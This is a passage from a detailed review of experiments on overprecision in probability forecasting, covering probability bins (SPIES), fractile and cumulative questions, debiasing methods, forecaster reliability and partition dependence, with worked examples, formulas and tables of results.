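If filling in bins taught people to doubt themselves, they should also be less confident in their next answer, as they seemed to be in the 2010 experiments. Hu and Simmons suspected that people in those experiments had instead lost confidence as the quiz went on. In their supplementary Study S1, they asked 1,915 people for best guesses about other people's preferences. Half then filled in bins, and everyone gave a 90% interval for the same question. The intervals averaged 29.3 percentage points after bins and 29.5 without them, so there was no carryover. The ranges calculated from the bins averaged 39.7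 points, so people typically stated a much narrower range than the one their bins had just implied.

The sample was large enough that an increase of more than about 1.3 points is unlikely, whereas the increase in the 2010 quiz was about five years on a scale of 100. However, the later test differed in that everyone had already committed to a best guess, which may have kept their intervals close to it. Hu and Simmons's objection about order also does not apply to Haran's experiment in which a comparison group practised with direct ranges. But that experiment was small and found carryover with only one of its two sets of practice numbers.

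### Confidence in a guess and calibration of the bins

Hu and Simmons measured how sure people were of a single guess, not how often their ranges contained the truth. Using bins could make people too sure of a guess and still improve their ranges. For example, a company that plans its stock using only its sales staff's binned forecasts doesn't need a separate confidence rating.

We can test this roughly, because Hu and Simmons report the average probability people gave to the bin containing their guess and to the three bins around it. From these figures, we can estimate the chance people assigned through the bins to a result within five points of their guess, and compare it with the chance they stated when asked directly.

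In Study 3, for example, people who guessed first said they had a 51% chance of being right, but the probabilities they gave to the bins implied a chance of 29% to 37%, and they were right 23% of the time. The implied range assumes that probability is even within each bin. These people gave 35% to the bin containing their guess and 66% to that bin and its two neighbours together, which leaves about 15.5% for each neighbour. A guess of 65% would be right if the answer were between 60% and 70%, which covers the whole 61–70% bin and a tenth of the bin below it, for a total of about 37%. A guess of 60% would be right if the answer were between 55% and 65%, which covers six-tenths of its own bin and half of the next, for a total of about 29%.

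The same calculation for the other studies with suitable bins gives these figures:

| Study | Chance people stated | Chance implied by their bins | How often they were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63% | about 55% | 36% |
| 3, guess before bins | 51% | 29–37% | 23% |
| 4, approximate guesses | 51% | 25–31% | 17% |
| 5, less obvious answers | 54% | 28–35% | 29% |
| 7 | 50% | 27–34% | 26% |
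| 8 | 52% | 30–39% | 19% |
| 9 | 62% | 37–49% | 35% |
| 10 | 61% | 36–45% | 42% |

In every row, the confidence implied by the bins was closer to the truth than the stated chance. It was still too high in most of the studies, but by much less. This suggests that someone who uses only the bins may gain from them even if filling them in makes the forecaster slightly surer of her guess.

If people thought the probability was highest near their guess, rather than even across the bin, the bins would imply a higher chance than the table shows. Task demand could also explain part of the improvement, since people may put probability in distant bins just because the question offers them. That probability has to come from the bins near the guess, and because people are overconfident, moving it happens to make them more accurate. The forecasts improve either way, but in that case the size of the correction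 depends on how many bins the question writer supplied, not on what the forecaster knows. The table also doesn't cover 90% ranges. Hu and Simmons do not report how often the ranges from their bins contained the truth, so their experiments do not contradict the higher hit rates of 2010.

The task-demand objection also matters when researchers use bins to measure certainty rather than to reduce it. Don Moore, who helped develop SPIES and gave Hu and Simmons feedback on their paper, still measures certainty this way. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), his plan for a study comparing people with AI language models, uses the spread of a reported belief distribution as its key measure, with a narrower spread indicating greater certainty. If people put probability on outcomes they think are impossible, this measure will make them look less certain than they are.

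None of Hu and Simmons's samples consisted of experts, and they say their results cannot show how bins would affect expert forecasts. Experts may start with a different level of confidence and may already consider a wider range of outcomes. The sports studies offer a small hint about the effect of knowledge, because they included a short quiz on players and their teams. In Study 9, bins raised confidence more among people who knew less about basketball, but the other four sports studies found no significant relationship of this kind.

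### Spread in the world and ignorance about it

A forecaster who considers every bin still has to decide how widely to spread her probabilities. She has reason to spread them because outcomes vary, and separately because she may not know how they vary. Soll and colleagues call the variation aleatory uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose someone has to estimate the high temperature on a randomly chosen day in a city she has never visited. She correctly believes that daily highs there have a standard deviation of 15°F over the year. Her best guess for the average is 65°F, but she knows little about the city, and her uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 20°F. The actual temperature can differ from 65°F for both reasons:

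difference from 65°F = error in her average + that day's departure from the true average

If the two parts are independent, their variances add to 15² + 20² = 625, so the standard deviation of the whole is 25°F. With bell-shaped distributions, her 90% range should extend about 41°F on either side of 65°F. Even though she knows exactly how variable the weather is, she will be badly overprecise if she allows only for that variation. Her range will extend about 25°F on either side, and ranges like it will contain the truth only about 68% of the time.

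If she knew the city better, ignoring her uncertainty about the average would lower her hit rate less. If that uncertainty were 8°F, the combined standard deviation would be 17°F, and ranges based on the weather alone would have a hit rate of about 85%.

Soll and colleagues tested which of these two kinds of uncertainty people leave out. In their first experiment, 594 people estimated quantities such as the commuting time of a random worker, or the income of a random household, in a randomly chosen American city. Participants set a slider for each bin to show how likely it was relative to the others. Unlike in SPIES, the sliders did not have to total 100%, so the researchers rescaled them afterwards. The true distributions came from census and weather records.

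To measure how tightly people concentrated their probabilities, Soll and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. They ranked each person's bins from most to least probable and plotted the running total of the probabilities. If A is the area under that curve and N is the number of bins, then

G = N/(N − 1) × (2A − 1)

G measures how concentrated a distribution is. It is 0 if every bin has the same probability and 1 if a single bin has all the probability. The researchers calculated G for each person's answers and for the true distribution. They also calculated it by keeping the person's ranking of the bins but adding up the true probabilities, which gives the concentration that the person's knowledge justified.

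They illustrate the difference with a made-up judge who estimates finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon. She gives 38% to her favourite bin, from five to six hours, but only 7.8% of runners finished in that time, while 58% finished between three and four hours. Her probabilities are less concentrated than the true times (G = 0.40 against 0.69), but she is still overprecise because she gave high probabilities to the wrong bins. Her ranking of the bins justified a G of only −0.12, which is negative because the bins she thought likely tended to be the less common ones.

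In the experiment, people's answers had an average G of 0.435, close to the true distributions' 0.404. Given what they knew, it should have been only 0.238. On average, they overestimated the probability of their favourite bins by about 10 percentage points. So people gave roughly the right spread for the outcomes, but they did not widen it to allow for the chance that they had the wrong idea of the distribution.

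The match was an average over five topics, and people did worse on some of them. They made incomes look too concentrated (0.41 against a true value of 0.28) and temperatures not concentrated enough (0.52 against 0.60). Their answers varied less between topics than the true distributions did, so some of the match may have come from a habit of filling in sliders similarly whatever the question.

Soll and colleagues also told some participants the median, such as the city's median household income. Participants without this information knew less and should have spread their probabilities more widely, but both groups concentrated their probabilities almost equally (0.437 without the median and 0.433 with it). Those who knew the median were less overprecise only because they put their probabilities in better places.

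The second experiment tested whether people think about how much they know only when something draws their attention to it. The researchers told some of the 672 participants the most common bin for three questions, then announced that they would no longer provide it. These participants did not spread their probabilities more widely than the others did. This is a problem for the theory behind bins, because showing people all the possible outcomes does not make them consider how wrong their estimates of the likelihoods could be. But all the participants in these two experiments used sliders, so the results cannot show whether direct intervals would have been better or worse.

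The third experiment asked 960 people who had passed a maths quiz a simpler question. One group estimated what percentage of people fell in the most common bin, whichever bin that was. The other group chose the bin they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. The second group's estimates should be lower unless they are certain which bin is most common. For example, someone might think that the most common bin holds 40% of people and that any other bin she might have chosen holds 20%. If she is 60% sure she chose the most common bin, her estimate should be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%.

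People who estimated the size of the most common bin said 42%, close to the true figure of 41%. People who chose a bin themselves gave almost the same answer, 41%, but the bins they chose held only 28% of the population. They knew how concentrated the population was but did not lower the probability to allow for having chosen the wrong bin.

Soll and colleagues also asked some people how confident they were that they had identified, or could identify, the most common bin. The answers show that people made some allowance for their ignorance. Among those who were "not at all confident", the probabilities for a chosen bin were about 14 percentage points lower than the estimates for the most common bin, which is the right direction. Among those who were "extremely confident", they were about 15 points higher, which is a mistake because even a person who is certain of her choice should give the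 same figure for both.

Soll and colleagues think that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add the variances. In the temperature example, averaging 15°F and 20°F gives a standard deviation of 17.5°F, but the correct figure is 25°F. If the forecaster knew the city well enough that her uncertainty about its average was only 5°F, the correct figure would be about 16°F, but averaging would give 10°F. Her range would be too narrow even for someone who knew the city's average temperature exactly.

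## Experiments on fractile questions and their alternatives

SPIES changes several things about a direct interval question at once. In other experiments, researchers have changed only one or two of them, for example by asking for each end of a range separately or by giving people a range and asking how likely it is to contain the true value. The results help explain why bins widen people's ranges, and some of these changes take less effort than filling in bins.

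### Asking for each end separately

In 2004, Soll and Klayman compared three ways of asking people when an event happened. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) gives the wording of each. In the direct format, people gave two dates between which they were 80% sure the event fell. In the two-point format, they gave a date they were 90% sure the event came after and, separately, a date they were 90% sure it came before. The three-point format also asked for a date that the event was equally likely to come before or after.

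The two-point questions ask for the 10th and 90th fractiles, which also define an 80% range, but people's answers to them were less overprecise. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the essay by Dorst and Mandelkern, reports one comparison in which the 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them directly and 57% of the time when they gave the ends separately. If we again assume a bell curve, the direct ranges were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and the two-point ranges about 62%.

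The usual explanation is that a separate question for each end of the range makes people search their memory twice. Suppose someone has to date Mozart's birth. When she looks for an early limit, she may recall that his music sounds later than Bach's. When she looks for a late limit, she may recall that he died before Beethoven wrote his symphonies. If she had to give both limits at once, she might stop after the first thought. Park and Budescu compare the two answers to estimates from two different people, each with their own errors.

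However, two searches widen the range on average only if the question about the lower end leads her to reasons for an earlier date and the question about the upper end leads her to reasons for a later one. If the searches only turned up different facts at random, the average width would not change. Suppose one set of facts suggests 1750 and another suggests 1760, and she always allows ten years on the relevant side. If she uses the first set for the lower end and the second for the upper, her range is 1740–1770. If she uses them the other way round, it is 1750–1760. The average width is 20 years, the same as with one search.

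Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found evidence of such an outward push. In their experiment, as described in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), one group gave both ends of a range, a second gave only the lower end and a third gave only the upper end. The range was wider when different people supplied the two ends. No one in the single-end groups could have combined two searches, so asking for just one end must have moved people's answers outwards. This does not show that they remembered more, because they may only have felt less need to keep the range narrow.

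Another way to make people think more than once is to ask about intermediate dates. Park and Budescu describe an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which MBA students gave 90% ranges for three financial indicators. Students who forecast one, two and then three months ahead gave wider ranges than students who forecast only three months ahead.

If answers from two searches resemble answers from two people, combining the ranges of several real people might also help. Gaba and colleagues tried this with 90% ranges from 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage. Averaging the analysts' lower ends and their upper ends left the combined ranges overprecise, because the average of several narrow ranges is still narrow. Taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end among 20 analysts overcorrected, with a hit rate close to 100%. Park and Budescu tested a rule between these two on Soll and Klayman's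 data and one other set. They took the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends, which worked best of the rules they tried. Combining ranges leaves each person as overprecise as before, but an organisation that consults several experts may only need the combined range.

### Judging a range instead of producing one

People also tend to be less overprecise when the questioner names the values and they supply the probabilities. *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) reports that Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1978) and Abbas and colleagues (2008) both found better calibration with cumulative questions than with fractile questions. The range-adjusting method of Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) relies on this difference.

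Juslin, Winman and Hansson later proposed an explanation called naive sampling, in which people can hold only a few relevant examples in mind and treat the spread of those examples as the true spread.

Suppose a manager has to say how long a project will take, and she remembers four similar projects that took 5, 7, 8 and 12 months. She gives 5–12 months as her range. If the new project is the same kind of project as the other four, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the order of the five from shortest to longest. It will fall outside her range if it comes first or last, and the chance of that is 2/5. Her range therefore has a 60% chance of being right, even though it contains every case she remembers. With n remembered cases, the chance is

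(n − 1)/(n + 1)

so she would need to remember 19 projects before a range from the shortest to the longest had a 90% chance.

Suppose someone asks her how likely the project is to take between 6 and 10 months. Two of her four projects did, so she says 50%. This estimate is crude, because with four projects she can only answer 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but it is not biased. If a span covers 60% of all such projects, then on average 60% of the ones she remembers will fall within it, however few she remembers. So the same memories can produce ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are right on average.

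If this is what happens, narrow ranges are a genuine error of inference. The manager's memories may be representative, but she should widen her range because she has so few of them. A statistician with four observations from a bell curve would extend a 90% range about 2.6 sample standard deviations on either side of their average. A statistician who knew the true average and standard deviation would need only 1.64 standard deviations.

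Ferretti and colleagues consider the evidence for naive sampling weak, along with that for the other leading explanations of overprecision. Some experiments that Soll and colleagues review also fit naive sampling badly. A handful of remembered cases would usually have too small a spread, but people in these experiments overestimated the spread. When Nisbett and Kunda asked students to estimate how their peers' attitudes and habits were distributed, the estimated distributions had standard deviations about 10% larger than the true ones. In 2015, Moore, Carter and Yang asked people about a Galton board, a device in which balls bounce off rows of pegs into slots. People overestimated the spread of the balls, yet their ranges were still too narrow. People in these experiments seem to have made too little allowance for being wrong about where the distribution lay.

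Cumulative questions might also work better simply because the questioner's choice of values gives the forecaster a hint. If a questionnaire asks for the chance that a river is shorter than 3,000 km, someone who had been thinking of 500 km may reconsider. Ferretti and colleagues tested cumulative questions without this hint, in an experiment described below.

### Ranges that ignore the confidence requested

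A 99% range should be much wider than a 75% range, about 2.2 times as wide for a bell curve. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people's ranges barely changed with the confidence requested, and Dorst and Mandelkern cite a comparison in which 99% and 75% ranges had statistically indistinguishable widths. If both ranges reflected the same belief distribution, that distribution would need a very strange shape, with 24% of the probability in thin strips just outside the 75% range and only 1% beyond them.

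How overprecise a range is depends partly on the confidence level requested. Mandel and colleagues report that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. This is roughly what would happen if everyone gave a 70% range whatever level was requested. The pattern is not universal, because the 50% ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's subjects contained only a third of the true values.

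People also seem to know that their 90% ranges are too narrow. In another experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many contained the truth. The average estimate was six.

Yaniv and Foster suggested in the 1990s that people trade accuracy for informativeness, preferring a narrow range that may be wrong to a wide one that gives the listener little information. Dorst and Mandelkern developed this idea into a theory of guessing. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. If a friend asks what will happen, "Joe will win" is a sensible guess, although it is more likely to be wrong than right. "Joe, Don or Ron will win" is certain to be right but useless.

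How informative an answer is depends on the question. Dorst and Mandelkern divide the possible populations of the United Kingdom into ten bands of 10 million. If someone asks which range contains the population, "60–80 million" rules out eight bands and "50–100 million" only five, so people who want to be informative will give a narrower range. But if someone asks only for a lower limit, "60 million" is no more specific than "50 million", so people no longer have this reason to give a narrow range. This would explain why people give wider ranges when they state the ends separately. It would also explain why people can offer a 90% range and then immediately rate it at 60%, because "six out of ten" is as specific an answer as "nine out of ten".

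Dorst and Mandelkern simulated forecasters with perfectly calibrated beliefs who traded accuracy for informativeness when they stated a range. The more the forecasters valued informativeness, the lower their hit rates fell. The simulation shows that the theory could account for overprecision, but naive sampling could account for some of the same findings. For example, someone who bases each range on four remembered cases, and then recalls four new cases to judge it, will also give it a 60% chance, on average, of containing the true value.

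The Pittsburgh temperature forecasts in the 2010 experiments are harder to explain with the theory. Fractile questions should have removed the pressure to give narrow ranges, but fractile ranges and direct intervals had the same hit rate.

If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, someone who gives a narrow range is offering a useful guess when the researcher wanted something else, so the range does not show that her beliefs are wrong. One reader objected that giving such a guess would still be irrational if she understood the question and stood to gain from answering it correctly. Dorst and Mandelkern replied that most experiments do not reward honest ranges, and that they did not know of a payment scheme that would. The interval score is such a scheme because it is proper, meaning that people get their best expected score by reporting the range they actually believe.

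In their 2016 experiment, Ferretti and colleagues explained a scoring rule to the participants and promised €100 to whoever scored best. Half the true values still fell outside the 90% ranges. However, a single prize for the top scorer is a poor test of whether rewards encourage honest answers, because someone competing with a hundred others might reasonably gamble on narrow ranges.

*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* provides better evidence that overprecision is not just an effect of people trying to be informative in conversation. In its experiment, people estimated a quantity without having to state a range, knowing that an error in one direction would be worse than an error in the other. Someone who is unsure should shift her estimate well toward the safer side, just as a newspaper seller with a high profit margin should order extra copies. People shifted their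 estimates less than they should have, given how much they actually knew. A wish to be informative would not obviously cause this, since a shifted estimate is just as specific as an unshifted one.

Dorst and Mandelkern cite estimates that people would have to widen their ranges 5 to 17 times to reach a 90% hit rate, which would make the ranges useless in daily life. Soll and Klayman's estimate that ranges are 40% as wide as they need to be implies a factor of only 2.5. With that factor, a dinner guest who would have said "between 5:15 and 5:45" would say "between about 4:50 and 6:10", which the cook could still use. A planner who treats the guess as a 90% range will be surprised just as often whether the forecaster misjudged her own knowledge or only misunderstood the question.

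### The four-step method

If people give much the same range whatever confidence the researcher requests, the researcher can instead let them choose a range and then ask how sure they are that it contains the true value. Teigen and Jørgensen found less overprecision when people did this. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) turned the idea into a procedure for experts, who give the lowest and highest realistic values, a best estimate, and then the probability that the truth lies between the two limits.

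Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' main result, as quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, is that the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is 11.9 percentage points too low, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 20.3 points. They describe this as much less overconfidence than in previous studies. But those studies used other questions and other people, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the method than a randomised experiment on the same questions would be.

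Since each person chooses her own confidence level, researchers have to rescale the ranges before they can compare them. Mandel and colleagues did so with a simple rule. If L and U are the limits, B is the best estimate, C is the person's confidence and S is the confidence the researcher wants, the new limits are

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 30 and a range of 20–50, and is 60% sure the range contains the true value. To get an 80% range, the researcher multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which widens the range to about 17–57.

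The rule widens a range in proportion to confidence, but for a bell curve the width has to grow faster. If a calibrated person's 60% range were rescaled to 80%, its hit rate would be only about 74%. The discrepancy is smaller when the stated confidence is closer to the target.

Mandel and colleagues used the four steps to test a different claim, that people should give the limits before the best estimate. Several widely used procedures for consulting experts recommend this order. The argument is that people who start with a best estimate will set their limits too close to it, and that thinking about extremes first will also improve the best estimate. In three online experiments with 550 people in the final samples, one group gave the best estimate first and the other gave it last. Each person answered 18 questions about percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head,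 or the share of the survey's respondents who had petted a cat in the last three days.

The order did not significantly affect the ranges, which averaged about 42 percentage points wide. People were about 74% sure of them. After rescaling to 80%, the hit rates in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%. The rescaling rule cannot explain much of the shortfall from 80%, because a calibrated person who was 74% sure of every range would still have had a hit rate of about 78%.

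Soll and Klayman also found that it did not matter whether people gave the middle estimate first, second or last. Block and Harper found in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) that writing down a best estimate first reduced overprecision, but Mandel and colleagues did not see this benefit.

The best estimates seemed to improve a little when the limits came first. They were on average 1.5 to 1.9 points closer to the truth, compared with typical errors of about 21 points. Mandel and colleagues emphasise that eight of their nine tests of this effect were not significant. But all nine differences went in the same direction, and the three experiments together gave a small positive effect of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). A researcher who needs the limits anyway might as well ask for them first.

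These experiments do not show whether the four steps are better than a direct interval question, because every participant used the four steps. The hit rates also come from unusually careful participants. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of people's answers were incomplete or contradictory, for example with a best estimate outside the limits. Of the 545 people who completed the last experiment, only 154 remained in the analysis. In all three, people excluded for contradictory answers had scored lower on a reasoning test.

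Mandel and colleagues think that other methods make better use of the extra questions if the goal is accuracy. For example, researchers can ask for three or four logically related probabilities and then adjust them to obey the rules of probability. In one earlier experiment, doing this with four judgments improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations. SPIES enforces one of those rules while people answer, by holding the total at 100%. However, the experiment measured the accuracy of probabilities, so it does not show how much the fixed total helps with overprecise ranges.

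### Bets, counterfactuals and automatic stretching

Analysts often try to widen an expert's range after the expert has given it. They may ask the expert to explain how the truth could lie outside the range, or offer an imaginary bet that it lies inside. Ferretti and colleagues tested both techniques in 2016 with 110 students at the Polytechnic University of Turin, who answered ten questions on the environment and general knowledge.

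All the students first gave a lowest and a highest value between which they were absolutely sure the truth lay. Half then answered fractile questions, giving the values at the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The rest answered cumulative questions about three values that the researchers placed 10%, 50% and 90% of the way between each student's limits.

The students then reconsidered their limits. In the counterfactual groups, they revised a limit if they could think of an explanation for a value beyond it. In the betting groups, they imagined winning €1 if the true value was inside the limit and paying €100 if it was outside. Accepting this bet makes sense only if the chance of a value beyond the limit is less than 1 in 101, so the researchers asked students who refused the bet to move the limit outwards.

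The students revised only about a third of their answers. They revised more often after looking for explanations than after considering bets, but the number of misses did not fall significantly. About 50% of the true values fell outside the 90% ranges, when only 10% should have. Cumulative questions gave slightly fewer misses than fractile questions (p = 0.07).

The true miss rate may have been even higher. Ferretti and colleagues removed 107 answers in which the student's lowest value was more than three times the truth or the highest was less than a third of it. All of these ranges missed the truth, and including them raises the miss rate from about 50% to about 56%, although some of these students may have only confused their units.

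Ferretti and colleagues had expected cumulative questions to help more, as they had in the earlier studies. They suggest that the benefit was small because the students set their own limits. Suppose a student says that the area of Italy is between 200,000 and 280,000 km². The researchers then ask her for the probabilities that it is below 208,000, 240,000 and 272,000 km². The true area is about 300,000 km², so her range will miss it whatever probabilities she gives.

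This result suggests that, for bins as well as cumulative questions, people do not become much better calibrated just by supplying probabilities instead of values. The values also have to come from outside the range they first thought of. Ferretti and colleagues recommend that the researcher provide the limits, as SPIES does, but warn that people may treat those limits as information about the answer. The information in the limits cannot fully explain SPIES's advantage, since SPIES beat direct intervals in the election-year quiz, where everyone knew the full range.

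Betting was more useful for correcting the median. A person should think the truth is equally likely to lie above or below her median, so she should have no preference about which side to bet on. But in 42% of the answers to fractile questions, the student preferred one side. After students adjusted these medians, 106 medians were closer to the truth and 57 were further away. Adjustments did not help with cumulative questions, where the researchers had estimated the medians from the students' probabilities, since 95 medians moved closer and 96 moved further away.

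In *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*, Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) went on to test automatic stretching, which does not depend on the forecaster finding a reason to change her mind. The researcher multiplies the width of her initial range, then asks for the distribution again over the new range. If she thinks a river is between 1,000 and 2,000 km long, a multiplier of 1.5 changes the limits to 750 and 2,250 km. Two experiments with general knowledge questions compared automatic stretching with bets and counterfactuals, using both fractile and cumulative questions.

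Bets and counterfactuals again did little to reduce overprecision. Stretching the range reduced it more, especially with cumulative questions. This fits the explanation for the disappointing 2016 results. After the researcher stretches the range, cumulative questions cover values that the respondent had originally excluded, so the respondent can no longer leave them out by default.

Stretching also leaves the forecaster some control, because she can give the added values almost no probability if she still thinks them impossible. But Hu and Simmons's objection about task demand applies to the added values too. Someone also has to choose the multiplier, and one that corrects the average person will be too large for someone who was already well calibrated and too small for someone who was badly overprecise. On general knowledge questions, a researcher can check the results and choose a better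 multiplier, but to do this for an event that has not happened yet, she needs comparable forecasts that she can already score.

### Identifying good forecasters

Organisers of forecasting tournaments also want to know which forecasters to trust. For this they need reliable scores, meaning that someone who does well on one set of questions tends to do well on the next. In a 2024 conference poster, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the reliability of bins and fractiles with 1,147 people recruited online.

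The participants completed five surveys of forecasting questions. For example, they forecast the value of the dollar in roubles at the end of May 2024. In the partitioned format, they assigned probabilities to five bins, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the fractile format, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for the value.

Fractile scores were much more consistent than bin scores. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fractiles and 0.26 with bins. Accuracy in the middle three surveys explained 66% of the differences in people's fractile scores in the first and fifth surveys, but only 17% for bin scores. Zhu and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well scores on different questions agree and is close to 1 when the same people do well on all of them. On sets of six questions, it ranged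 from 0.54 to 0.76 for fractiles and from 0.06 to 0.56 for bins.

Bins discard some of the information that separates good forecasters from bad ones. If one person is sure the dollar will be worth 86 roubles and another is sure it will be worth 89, and one bin covers both values, both put 100% on that bin and get the same score. Using simulated forecasts, Zhu and colleagues showed that people's bin scores are also close together when the outcome is near what everyone expected. They also showed that when the outcome is very surprising, only poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right bin can get a perfect score.

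This difference in reliability doesn't make fractiles a better remedy for overprecision. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time in every survey is consistent but badly calibrated. The two formats also had different scoring rules, which may explain part of the difference.

A few people may also have misunderstood the fractile questions. Their values went down when they should have gone up, or rose to a peak at the median and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. If the same people misunderstood the question in every survey, they would have got consistently terrible scores, which would make fractile scores look more reliable even though they partly measured who understood the instructions. Zhu and colleagues recommend fractiles for finding talented forecasters, but say the questions need a clearer design.

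The main comparisons were:

| Format or technique | Comparison | Sample or task | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate ends (fractile) | Direct interval | 80% ranges, in a comparison cited by Dorst and Mandelkern | Hit rate of 57%, against 39% |
| Cumulative | Fractile | Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards; Abbas and colleagues | Better calibration with cumulative questions |
| Cumulative, within the person's own limits | Fractile | 110 students (Ferretti and colleagues) | About 50% misses overall; slightly fewer with cumulative questions (p = 0.07) |
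| Four-step method | Previous studies | Experts (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | Hit rate of 68% for 80% ranges |
| Four steps, limits first | Four steps, best estimate first | 550 people online (Mandel and colleagues) | Hit rates of 62% to 67% for 80% ranges; no significant effect of order |
| Automatic stretching | Bets and counterfactuals | Two experiments on general knowledge (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt) | Stretching reduced overprecision more, especially with cumulative questions |
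| Fractile | Partitioned | 1,147 people online (Zhu and colleagues) | Correlation between surveys of 0.58, against 0.26 |

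## How the choice of bins moves the answer

The question writer's choice of bins affects a forecaster's answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split between the bins they see, which is 25% each with four bins and 10% each with ten. Because of this bias, the usual form of partition dependence, a question writer can make an early date look more likely just by dividing the early years more finely.

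### Starting from equal probabilities

Fox and Clemen think that people start by giving every bin the same probability, the "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this bias both for separate events and for continuous quantities, where the edges between bins are arbitrary.

Psychologists had seen something similar in the 1970s with fault trees, which list the possible causes of a failure, such as a car not starting. When researchers remove some causes from the list, people should move the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they move too little. Earlier explanations were that people think more about the causes they can see, are unsure what each category covers, or feel they ought to use every category. Fox and Clemen conclude that these explanations cannot fully account for partition dependence. Some of the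 probability on distant bins may therefore come from people starting with an equal split and adjusting it too little, rather than from the task demand that Hu and Simmons raise in their objection.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found the same tendency without showing anyone a list of bins. They asked two groups about the same event in different words. They asked one group for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it is not) and an ignorance prior of 1/2. They asked the other for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a prior of 1/7.

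*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) collects the original figures. In the first experiment, 94 people answered three questions of this kind. Of those given wording that suggested many possibilities, 49% gave the answer that treats those possibilities as equally likely, compared with 19% of those given wording that suggested only two.

Wording that mentions many possibilities might simply make people give lower numbers. To rule this out, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so thinking of seven days should raise the answer above 1/2. The average answer rose from 61% to 72%.

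### A simple model of the pull

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe the effect as a weighted average of the person's belief and an equal split. If there are n bins, p is the person's belief about one of them and w is the strength of the pull, then

stated probability = w/n + (1 − w) × p

If w is 0, the person states her belief exactly. If w is 1, she ignores it and gives every bin the same probability. For a period made up of k bins, the first term becomes w × k/n.

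Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 believes there is a 10% chance that AI systems will reach a capability milestone by the end of 2030. Let w be 0.3 for illustration. Her belief always contributes 0.7 × 10% = 7%, but the rest of her answer depends on the bins.

| Bins | Part from the equal split | Part from her belief | Stated chance by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030; later or never | 0.3 × 1/2 = 15% | 7% | 22% |
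| By 2030; three bins for later dates or never | 0.3 × 1/4 = 7.5% | 7% | 14.5% |
| 2027; 2028; 2029; 2030; later or never | 0.3 × 4/5 = 24% | 7% | 31% |

Her belief is the same in every row, but the last set of bins gives an answer more than twice as large as the second set does. Her 10% would stay unchanged only if a tenth of the bins covered the period up to 2030.

The first row also applies to a cumulative question. Someone who gives the chance of an event by 2030 is using two bins, so under the model her answer moves towards 50%. If she believes the chance is 10%, she answers 22%, and if she believes it is 90%, she answers 78%.

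Other researchers write the model differently. Fox and Rottenstreich combined the ignorance prior with support theory, an older theory in which each description of an event has a certain amount of "support" and its probability is its share of the total. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, raises each belief to a power λ and rescales the results to total 100%:

stated probability = p^λ / (sum of p^λ over all the bins)

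λ = 1 gives accurate reports, and λ = 0 gives an equal split across the bins. Suleymanov derives the formula by modeling a person who wants to stay close to her belief but also prefers to be noncommittal.

The two formulas give similar answers in the example. Setting λ to about 0.58 keeps the first row at 22% and makes the second 15% and the third 34%, assuming that she spreads her belief evenly over the bins within each period. The formulas differ more for bins she has ruled out. With ten bins and w = 0.3, the weighted average puts 3% on a bin she thinks impossible, while in the power formula a bin's share falls to zero as her belief in it does.

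Suleymanov tested his formula on an experiment in which people judged the results of ten tosses of a fair coin. Overall, the formula with a single value of λ fitted the answers much better than the assumption that reports are accurate, but for some sets of bins that assumption fitted better. He therefore lets λ vary with the set of bins. If λ does vary, an estimate of it from one questionnaire may not apply to another with different bins.

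### How strong the pull is, and in whom

Fox and Rottenstreich's samples were small, so Ding and Feldman repeated four of their studies online with 603 Americans, after registering their plans. The belief should be the same under both wordings, so we can estimate w by dividing the difference between the average answers by the difference between the ignorance priors.

| Event | Priors suggested by the two wordings | Average answers | Implied w |
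| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
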